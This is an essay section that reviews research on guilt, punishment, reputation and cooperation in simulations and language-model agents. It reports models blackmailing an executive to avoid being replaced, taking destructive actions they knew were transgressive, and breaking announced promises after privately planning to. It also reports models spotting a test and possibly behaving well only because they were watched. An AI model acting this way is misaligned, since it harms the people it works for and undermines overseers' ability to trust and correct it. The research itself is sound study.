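Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe "guilt from blame", in which a player dislikes being blamed for letting someone down. This is the closest of their ideas to shame. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob can each steal Cleo's $2, and Cleo sees only that her money has gone. Suppose Bob doesn't steal and Ann's θ is 1.5. If Ann cares about the harm itself, stealing gives her 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1, so she abstains. If she cares only about blame, she takes the money, because Cleo suspects her and Bob equally and stealing gives her 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.5.

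Institutions can use shame to punish people at little cost, as when a tax agency publishes debtors' names. But this works only if the culprit is publicly identified. Anonymous reviewers have little to fear from publicity, so a journal has to rely more on their guilt.

People seem to keep their promises even without an audience. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the contractor experiment, intended to rule out concern about what outsiders might think as the explanation. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

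### Programs that punish themselves

Guilt seems like a disadvantage, since a person who suffers for every wrong they do should lose out to one who doesn't. In a July 2025 journal article, Cimpeanu and colleagues used simulations to study when guilt could survive anyway. Their agents were simple programs with fixed rules, not language models.

The programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and tended to copy others that scored well. In one version, a player that cooperated lost 1 point and its partner gained 2. Guilt was a penalty, γ, that a guilt-prone program deducted from its own score after defecting. Some guilt-prone programs then switched to cooperation, while others kept defecting and taking the penalty. Programs with "non-social" guilt took the penalty whatever their partner did. Those with "social" guilt took it only if their partner also penalized itself for defecting, and they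 lost an additional γₛ for finding out whether it did.

Over ten rounds, two programs with social guilt that change their ways both defect once, incur the penalty and then cooperate nine times, scoring 9 − γ − γₛ each. Against a guiltless defector, such a program keeps defecting. A program with non-social guilt does much worse against that defector because it starts cooperating after the first round and loses a point in each of the other nine, while the defector gains a total of 18.

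When every program could meet every other, non-social guilt never spread. Social guilt spread if programs gave up little to check on their partners, and it did best when the penalty was about as large as what a program gave up by cooperating. With a smaller penalty, a program loses less by not cooperating and taking the penalty than by cooperating.

Guilt did better when programs met only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 programs with four neighbours each, social guilt dominated for penalties from about 1 to 8 when checking reduced a program's payoff only slightly. In networks where a few programs had very many connections, even non-social guilt became common once the benefit of cooperation doubled, because guilt-prone programs formed clusters that shielded them from defectors. On the grid, though, the larger benefit often let plain cooperators without guilt take over, which shows that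 meeting only neighbours can be enough to sustain cooperation.

The simulations began with guilt already in the population, so they can't explain how it would arise. They also assume that a program can tell whether its partner really gave something up. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock objects that a chatbot loses practically nothing by apologizing and that a misaligned AI could fake remorse.

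### Emotion concepts inside language models

Language models have internal patterns that correspond to guilt. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion to get a "vector" for it. The "guilty" vector made words such as "guilt", "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" more likely, so it evidently doesn't separate guilt from shame sharply.

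Some of these vectors affect behavior. In one test, an earlier version of the model learned from company emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's written reasoning then showed few moral reservations. This result most resembles the loss of a conscience, but none of the results isolates guilt.

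*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that features linked to guilt and shame were active during problematic workarounds involving files. Strengthening negative emotions reduced destructive actions, while strengthening positive ones increased them. Something like guilt may therefore restrain the model, but negative emotions also include fear and sadness. The pattern isn't general, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail. Recognising a wrong also doesn't always prevent it. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes destructive actions for a user's sake while aware that they are transgressive.

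Guilt in people also lasts, so it can lead to amends days later. The emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current passage, and the model uses the same ones for any character. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state belonging to the assistant, although the model can recover what it needs from earlier text. Zare argues that evidence of an agent's own emotion would have to track the agent's history and go beyond the emotion concepts it learned from human text. For guilt, that would mean a pattern that appears when the agent itself has done wrong and fades once it has made amends.

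The evidence about painful states is no clearer. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that adding a "pain" vector to 25 models changed what they wrote in a consistent way, even from neutral prompts. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) asked models about their state while such a vector was active at about the original strength. They rarely named pain, though an unaltered model could recognise it in their answers. Text that sounds pained is therefore poor evidence that a model can report being in pain, let alone that it feels pain.

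### Conduct with and without an audience

A model with something like shame should behave better when others can see what it does. Jung and colleagues tested this with five small open models in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They told a model either that its choice was anonymous or that future opponents would see it. Publicity raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in models trained to reason at length and by 3.9 points in the others, though it sometimes lowered cooperation in the latter group.

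This is at best weak evidence of shame. The public version also mentioned a reputation score, which gives a purely selfish player a reason to cooperate. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the highest reputation than against those just below, as if exploiting the safest targets, which fits a selfish motive. Researchers would need an audience that can disapprove but can't affect later payoffs to separate shame from self-interest.

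Larger models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the blackmail scenario as a test so readily that it never resorted to blackmail. The final version may have behaved well because it thought it was being watched, or it may have treated the emails as fiction. Either way, its restraint in the test is weak evidence of what it would do unobserved.

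### Do promises bind language models?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios across six games, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. But the researchers had assigned the promises. A model that ignored its assigned promise would break it about half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options, or about two thirds of the time overall. The result looks more like weak commitment to promises the models never chose than a tendency to deceive.

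In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose its actual move. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where the group's reward depended on its least diligent member, but it did so 61.9% of the time in a game where somebody had to volunteer to give up some reward. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across the games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where rates were highest, agents had already written over 90% of these breaches into their private plans.

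Those figures overstate the harm. In the game where diners split a bill, Llama agents nearly always announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. The protocol also asked agents separately for their intended action and their planned announcement, which may have suggested that the two could differ. In the noisy games with Gemma, agents not told to deceive almost always kept their word, so a model's honesty in one setting is evidently a poor guide to its honesty in another.

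A promise is also owed to a particular person, who can release the promiser from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept their promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned first, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, and nearly all the models resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. They seem to have treated promises largely as instructions. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes a failure that occurs when the promise is made, in which agents promise things that their tools or memory don't allow them to do.

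None of these experiments tests guilt aversion, because none varies what the partner expects while holding the payoffs and the promise fixed. Nobody seems to have run the contractor game with a language model in that way.

### Repair without feeling

A supplier who is compensated for a lost order is no better off if the agent also feels guilty, and Cimpeanu's programs cooperated without feeling anything. These examples give some reason to think that an institution only needs agents to repair the harm they cause.

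Besides prompting people to repair harm when asked, guilt leads some to confess to mistakes that nobody has noticed, and the prospect of it stops others from doing wrong. It also makes wrongdoing unpleasant even when there is no fine. Some agents have apologised after a conflict, but they may show none of these other effects. A better test would be to let an agent make a mistake that only it could discover, arrange for disclosure to set back its assigned task, and see whether it owned up and behaved differently the next time.

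Designers can partly replace guilt and shame with financial penalties. For example, an agent's operator could leave a deposit that the supplier keeps if a promised order falls through. Nobody would then have to decide whether the agent was sorry. The deposit would not address wrongs that the supplier never discovers.

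## Costly punishment, reputation and the evolution of cooperation

Deposits and fines work only if somebody collects them. In a group, each member would rather leave that job to the others, as with guarding a shared canal at night.

### What a penalty costs

In the earlier four-player public goods game, a player who withholds all 20 tokens while the others contribute everything gains 12 and costs each of the others 8. Suppose a second stage lets players see one another's contributions and pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Four of these punishments cancel the free-rider's gain, and a fifth turns it into a loss.

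Suppose one player buys four points and the free-rider contributes fully in the next round. The punisher spends 4 tokens and gains 8, while the two players who didn't punish gain 8 each without spending anything. Economists call such players second-order free-riders, because they contribute to the pot but not to punishing free-riders. If everyone waits for somebody else to punish, the free-rider goes unpunished. In the last round, or when the experimenter reshuffles the groups every round, a punisher can't expect to recover the 4 tokens.

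Punishment is also wasteful. Four punishment points destroy 16 tokens, 4 from the punisher and 12 from the target, while one more full contribution adds only 12 to the group's total. The group therefore gains only if the target keeps contributing in full for at least two rounds.

Fehr and Gächter found that people punished others at their own expense even in groups that changed every round, and that contributions rose as a result. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) uses a human benchmark from this line of experiments of about 3 tokens contributed in the final round without punishment and 15 with it.

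People also come to prefer groups that allow punishment. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), participants chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could do neither. Many avoided the sanctioning group at first, but about 93% had chosen it by the final rounds.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that in some places many participants punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. One explanation is that free-riders take revenge on the cooperators they blame for punishing them. Where such punishment is common, contributing no longer protects a player from punishment, and the option to punish does less to promote cooperation.

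### Models that reward one another

In each of the 15 rounds, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their seven agents the choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people. Agents that joined the sanctioning institution received another 20 tokens to keep or spend. A token spent on a reward added 1 token to another member's payoff, and a token spent on punishment removed 3.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning institution (%) | Punishments per reward |
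|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100.0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 0.60 |

(The 92.9% for people covers only the final rounds, while the models' figures are averages over the whole game.)

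Llama contributed as much as people did, and three of the four conventional models almost always chose the sanctioning institution. The reasoning models (the last three in the table) contributed less, and o1-mini often argued explicitly for free-riding. But no model used sanctions as people did. People punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o almost exclusively rewarded.

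Sustaining cooperation requires more spending with rewards than with punishment. In a group of seven, contributing all 20 tokens costs a player about 15.4 tokens, because each token returns only 0.23 to that player. To offset that with rewards, the others would have to pay every contributor about 15 tokens more than they pay a free-rider, every round. To offset it with punishment, they would need to spend just over 5 tokens between them on each free-rider, and nothing once everybody contributes, because the threat is enough. Rewards, however, waste nothing, since every token one player gives up goes to another.

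A group that only rewards could therefore do well while everyone contributes but struggle to deter a determined free-rider. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand deterrence and may simply be optimising for pleasant interactions.

That may be right, but the conventional models had little to deter in these groups. None of their agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer, whereas some of the people in the original experiment free-rode at first. GPT-4o mini chose the institution without sanctions in about 41% of cases and still never free-rode, so its cooperation evidently didn't depend on rewards or punishments. GPT-4o provides the best evidence of reluctance to punish. Almost half of its contributions were below 15 tokens, and its agents responded with practically no punishment.

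Yet GPT-4o does punish in other settings. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had GPT-4o agents watch a player keep all of $10 instead of sharing it with a partner. The agents had lost nothing themselves, but could pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. Without further instructions, they did so every time. The two results don't contradict each other, because here the offence was blatant and the agents had no option to reward anybody. But they make it hard to attribute a fixed attitude towards punishment to GPT-4o.

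Cross and colleagues then gave the agents different personas and asked each one to consider how it weighed fairness against its own payoff. When a future partner would learn of the decision, 64.8% of the agents punished, compared with 48.9% when it stayed private. The researchers attribute the difference to reputation and the remaining punishment to intrinsic moral motivation. This would be a reasonable hypothesis to test in people, but it is weaker for GPT-4o because the researchers supplied the personas and raised the subject of fairness themselves.

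### Newer tests of punishment

The models in those two experiments are long out of date. Two experiments from 2026 used the game described at the start of this section, with four players, ten rounds and 3 tokens removed for each token spent. In both, the option to punish did not raise contributions and often lowered them.

Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Allowing punishment lowered final-round contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas in people it raises them by about 12. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open models from several developers. With punishment allowed, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared, by up to 53% of the endowment. They fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished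 anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

Part of the explanation is that these agents needed punishment less than people do. In Bin Tareaf's version without punishment, contributions rose in seven of the 11 models, stayed the same in three and declined in only one. Punishment helps people because their contributions would otherwise collapse, so it can't help in the same way when contributions hold up without it.

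The agents were also poor enforcers. Some of Teo's agents punished high contributors but showed no sign of revenge, since the punishment an agent received barely predicted what it gave in the next round. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did punish low contributors, and its contributions fell by only half a token. This is slight evidence that larger models might use punishment better. Neither experiment included a leading commercial model, so the question remains open for the agents companies are most likely to deploy.

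A designer could instead assign enforcement to a leader or to software. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), one member of the group becomes a leader who sees all contributions and can deduct tokens from the others. The group doesn't have to wait for a volunteer to punish, but it depends on the leader's honesty because the rules never deduct anything from the leader. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) compares voluntary punishment with a system in which software monitors a market and escalates the penalties.

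### Refusing to help

Reputation offers a cheaper sanction. A purchasing agent that hears of a supplier's dishonesty can take its business elsewhere, which may cost it nothing.

Economists study this with the donor game. In each round, one player can pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b, and the two never swap roles with each other, so help can't be repaid directly. Donors can, however, look at how the recipient has treated others. The simplest rule, image scoring, raises a player's score for helping and lowers it for refusing, and donors help only those whose score is high enough. If q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, image scoring can keep out players who never help as long as

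q × b > c.

If help is worth twice what it costs, donors need to know the recipient's record more than half the time.

The second-order problem returns in a new form, because a player who refuses to help a known cheat gets the same bad mark as the cheat. Helping everyone is safer for a player's reputation, but once enough players do that, cheats thrive again. More sophisticated rules solve this by letting a player in good standing refuse to help one in bad standing without losing that good standing.

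Gossip spreads the information that such rules need. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents sustained cooperation by reading one another's messages before deciding whom to help. Cross and colleagues found that gossip also raised contributions among GPT-4o agents in a public goods game.

They also tested ostracism. In people, contributions rise further when group members can use gossip to vote somebody out for a round. GPT-4o agents that had personas and considered what their partners were like did not contribute more when they had this option. They did so only when the researchers also asked each agent for the strategy that would maximise its long-term earnings. Contributions then declined over time in the basic game, as they do in people, and the threat of exclusion raised them. Like punishment, exclusion made a difference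 once the agents had a reason to misbehave.

### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, asked whether agents could develop rules of this kind without being given them. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played a donor game for 12 rounds. Donors chose how much to give, and recipients received twice that amount. No two agents met twice. Each donor saw how much the recipient had last given and to whom, how much that partner had given before then, and so on, up to three steps back.

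Before playing, every agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. The six agents with the most resources survived to the next generation. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs for each of three models.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became reliably more cooperative on average. Giving rose by 4.35% a generation in the best Claude run and 1.23% in the best Gemini 1.5 Flash run, but fell by 1.65% a generation in the best GPT-4o run. Example strategies changed in the same directions. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open by giving 40%, while one in the tenth generation planned to open with 62% and had a detailed formula for responding to stingy partners. In the corresponding GPT-4o examples, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

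The final resources exaggerate how much the models differed in generosity. In Vallinder and Hughes' charts, they reach the thousands for Claude, the hundreds for Gemini and only the tens for GPT-4o. But because gifts compound, a moderate difference in generosity can produce a large difference in resources. The average would end at about 394 units if every agent always gave half of what it had, and at about 5,400, or 14 times as much, if every agent always gave 80%.

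Chance also affected the results. Cooperation rose sharply in the three Claude runs where the first generation gave 50% to 54% on average, and failed in the two that began at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold below which a population slides into mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish one, but we would expect this pattern if agents mostly match what they see others give.

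In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Average resources rose in the Claude populations, fell sharply in the Gemini ones and barely changed for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that Claude could make use of punishment. However, Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, roughly four times in about 7,200, and punishments that rare can't have done much directly. The prompt also warned that "others may punish you too". That warning may have been enough to produce the rise, or the Claude runs may just have started better this time. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and impoverished one another.

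These models date from 2024, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting lesson is that agents with the same rules and goal can pass on very different habits, and that how an institution turns out may depend on how generous its first members happen to be.

### How models judge other people's conduct

Reputation also depends on who is judging, and people increasingly ask models to judge. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. Each description included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to call the potential helper good or bad.

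Nearly all the models rated helping a recipient in good standing as good and refusing as bad. Their ratings differed for recipients in bad standing, as do the standard rules. The researchers put these rules into a simulated population of 100 simple programs that could always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation, and that tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. The last column of the table gives the approximate level of cooperation when help was worth five times its cost and each program had the same reputation with all the others.

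| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75 |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24 |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing, so they were more likely to excuse a justified refusal to help. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging, and its rule produced the most cooperation. Small inconsistencies could reduce cooperation a lot. GPT-4o judged much as simple standing prescribes, but it sometimes approved of people who had refused to help someone good, and cooperation under its rule was low.

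The ranking changes when opinions are private. Llama's rule then led to almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is a cheat and refuses to help him, while Ben thinks Carl is honest. Under stern judging, Ben must regard Ann as bad, and people who disagree with him about Ann will soon regard him as bad too. Image scoring prevents disagreements from spreading this way because it ignores who the recipient was.

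A marketplace with one public rating for each seller resembles the situation where opinions are public, and companies whose agents keep their own notes resemble the one where opinions are private. A judge that suits one could therefore be harmful in the other. A designer can't fix this by asking for cooperation in general terms. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, which does better than stern judging when opinions are private but much worse when they are public.

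The study measured how models judge stories about people and applied those judgements to a population of simple programs. It leaves open whether an agent would follow its own rule if refusing a dishonest partner or helping an honest one set back its task.

### Imitation and voting at a shared lake

Agents that share a resource can also learn from one another's success or agree on a rule. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues compared the two in a simulated fishery in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Each agent decided how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount per round and could pay to punish others. The researchers didn't tell agents how their actions translated into payoffs, which made it harder to recite a strategy from the literature on such games. Agents saw how some of their peers had fared, and in each round they proposed a group rule and voted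 on the proposals. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

The agents started from a short principle, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish. Where fish grew back quickly, altruistic groups of the smaller models sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 did best there and often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o levelled off at around 30.

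The researchers then removed imitation, voting or both from groups of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only imitation lasted 17.6, and those with only voting lasted 27.1. Voting-only groups that began with selfish principles lasted longest, at 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that imitation can destabilise a selfish group because agents copy whoever caught the most fish recently. This explanation is sensible, since agents with the biggest catch look successful until the stock collapses.

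But voting didn't help every model. GPT-4o groups that could only vote lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. We also can't tell from the experiment how much punishment contributed, because the researchers removed it only in an earlier simulation with rule-based programs, where cooperation then declined quickly.

Public discussion can also have a large effect on some models and little on others. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 agents choose among nine neighbourhoods, where moves that benefited one agent could make the whole population worse off. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly acted in their own interest, but became considerably more altruistic when the researchers added a shared message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the group even without one. The researchers told all the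 agents to consider the population's welfare as well as their own, so the experiment measures how they balanced two stated goals.

### What users would select

In Vallinder and Hughes' experiment, poorly performing agents disappeared after each generation. Something similar could happen to real agents if users replace those that do badly for them, though it is unclear which dispositions would survive.

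Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this with 512 users. They prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either selfish or concerned for the group, then had them write strategies for three social dilemmas and turn them into code. Each user ran one of these strategies. After a few games, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random and tended to copy the model and attitude that had earned more.

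At the end of the simulation with groups of four, 40% of users in the public goods game still had agents with the group-minded prompt, as did 56% in a game with a shared natural resource. In groups of 64, the shares were 11% and 19%. Total welfare in the public goods game, on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, fell from 65% with groups of four to 4% with groups of 64.

Within any one group in the public goods game, a defector earns exactly 1 point more per round than a cooperator, so a user who looks at a groupmate's results will always see defection earn more. Cooperation can spread only because groups full of cooperators earn more than groups full of defectors, and chance produces such groups far more often with four members than with 64. Comparing these two sizes also exaggerates the effect of size itself. The multiplier was 2 in both cases, so contributing 1 point left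 an agent 0.5 points worse off in a group of four but 0.97 points worse off in a group of 64.

Selection also favoured the model whose selfish agents cooperated least. Selfish agents from Gemini often cooperated with one another and kept total welfare fairly high even when no group-minded agents were present. Selfish agents from GPT-5.4 Mini defected almost all the time and, on their own, produced nearly the worst possible outcome. But in public goods games with 64 players, 65% of users ended up with selfish GPT agents and 16% with selfish Gemini agents.

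Willis and colleagues present this as a warning about risks, not a forecast. The users in their model care only about payoffs and can switch freely, while real customers have habits, contracts and sometimes scruples. The agents were also anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a defector. In the donor game, where agents could see one another's records, the more generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, but in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Selection by users would probably reward cooperation only where partners can recognise and respond to it.

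Even there, selection would tend to work against agents that enforce rules at their own expense. In the four-player game, a contributor who buys four punishment points finishes the round 4 tokens behind a contributor who buys none. A company that compares purchasing agents by their quarterly savings would see what one of them spent on documenting and reporting a dishonest supplier, but not what the report saved other companies.

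## How reasoning and training change social behaviour

Users can only choose among the agents that developers offer. Developers decide how much a model reasons before it acts and what its training rewards, and both decisions can change how it treats others. Some researchers argue that more reasoning makes models more selfish, and others argue that training can produce lasting good behaviour. Both claims have good evidence, but not enough to establish their strongest versions.

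### Spontaneous giving, calculated greed

In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. They suggested that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection makes them less cooperative, an interpretation that other researchers still dispute. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) looked for the same pattern in language models.

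In one public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and contribute either everything or nothing. The pot is doubled and split equally, so a contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-off games. When it had to write out its reasoning in a fixed number of steps, contributions fell sharply at five or six steps, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of games. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 57.7%.

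Both instructions may have done more than give the model time to think. In one five-step example, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the rules contained no instruction to pursue its own payoff. A request to answer again can also suggest that the first answer was wrong.

Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. The first figure in each cell of the table is for the ordinary model, and the second is for its reasoning counterpart.

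| Models | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated (%) | Public goods game: contributed (%) | Dictator game: average share given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41, 32 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but the size of the drop varied widely. Outside the dictator game, DeepSeek-V3 already showed little spontaneous generosity without reasoning, so it could not drop much. Claude provides the cleanest comparison because the researchers switched reasoning on in a single model, whereas the other pairs are separate models whose training may differ in other ways. With reasoning on, Claude gave less in the dictator game but still cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

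Reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment. When one player took points from another, o1 paid to punish the taker in 59% of cases, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 did so every time, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

The researchers also had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them how long the game would last. The paper appears to report earnings as the group's gain over keeping everything, which is 4,000 points if everyone contributes in every round. Groups of GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points and groups of o1 agents averaged 740. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%, because the GPT-4o agents gradually reduced their contributions by more than the o1 agents increased theirs. Within a mixed group, o1 agents earned more by free-riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

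### Why reasoning might have this effect

Li and Shirado suggest that models give spontaneously because human feedback in post-training rewards prosocial answers. They trace the calculated greed to the history of reasoning techniques, some of which came from programs that play poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The first explanation is plausible, but the second seems doubtful, because breaking a problem into steps doesn't require treating it as a contest, and Claude 3.7 remained cooperative under the same general approach.

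A more direct explanation is that developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and coding problems and reward them for correct answers. A prisoner's dilemma written as a paragraph of rules and payoffs looks a lot like one of these problems, and the textbook answer is to defect.

A model might also defect because it takes the game for a test of optimal play. Li and Shirado told the model that it was participating in a study and that the preferable strategy was uncertain, but they gave it no goal. A model that thought it was being tested on game theory might defect there and still deal generously with a real supplier. Researchers could separate these explanations by hiding the same payoffs inside an ordinary work task. If cooperation recovered, the model had probably taken the original game for a test. Otherwise, training had more likely taught the model to maximise its own payoff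 wherever it can calculate one.

Results from later models suggest that reasoning does not generally lead to selfishness. In Affonso's comparison, models usually wrote some reasoning before choosing, and Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most rounds. Self-interest could explain cooperation in earlier rounds, when defecting could provoke retaliation, but Opus 4.6 also cooperated in more than half of the final rounds, when retaliation was no longer possible. The free-riding of OpenAI's o1 series seems to result more from how OpenAI trained those models than from longer reasoning.

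Comparing a model's behaviour with and without written reasoning may also become less informative, because switching off written reasoning doesn't guarantee an unreflective answer from a model that can solve problems without it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

### Rewarding moral play

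If training can make models play selfishly, it can presumably also make them play unselfishly. One way is to have a model play a game many times and add a moral term to the points that serve as its reward. The behaviour it learns depends on which moral term is used.

In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who receives double. If the partner gives, a player gets 200 points by giving and 300 by keeping. If the partner keeps, the player gets nothing by giving and 100 by keeping. Suppose a developer deducts 150 points whenever the model keeps its points and its partner gives. Giving then earns more points if the partner gives (200 against 150), but keeping still earns more if the partner keeps. A model that can predict its partner's choice should learn to give only when it expects its partner to give.

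If the developer rewards the pair's total instead, the model should learn to give to everybody, including cheats. The total is 400 if both give, 300 if one does and 200 if neither does, so giving always adds 100. The two models would behave identically with cooperative partners, so the developer would need to test the model with uncooperative ones, and preferably in different games, to find out what the training had produced.

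Li and Shirado cite earlier work in which learning algorithms overcame short-sighted self-interest through supervised training or reinforcement learning with other agents. They also cite evidence that training language models on games where everyone can gain makes their choices more prosocial. It is harder to tell whether a model has learned a principle. The "Kantian" GPT-4o, which learned from worked examples rather than rewards, cooperated in a new game but also rejected offers that it should have accepted under its own principle.

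### Teaching reasons

The best evidence that good conduct can transfer comes from training on advice and stories rather than games. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime when it had the chance in fictional workplaces. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also tended to explain its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

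Next, the researchers tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma, such as whether to evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude only gave advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), the rate was 19%.

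Training on cases like the test did not transfer well to very different situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on such cases, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods and without those cases.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories of AIs behaving well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

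These improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues had chosen tasks that reward harmless behaviour. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. Their tests also measured restraint from serious wrongdoing, such as blackmail, but not other dispositions that institutions need, such as a willingness to forgive a late delivery.

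The good conduct also seems to depend partly on the name "Claude". Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it wasn't called Claude. After the training on documents, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think.

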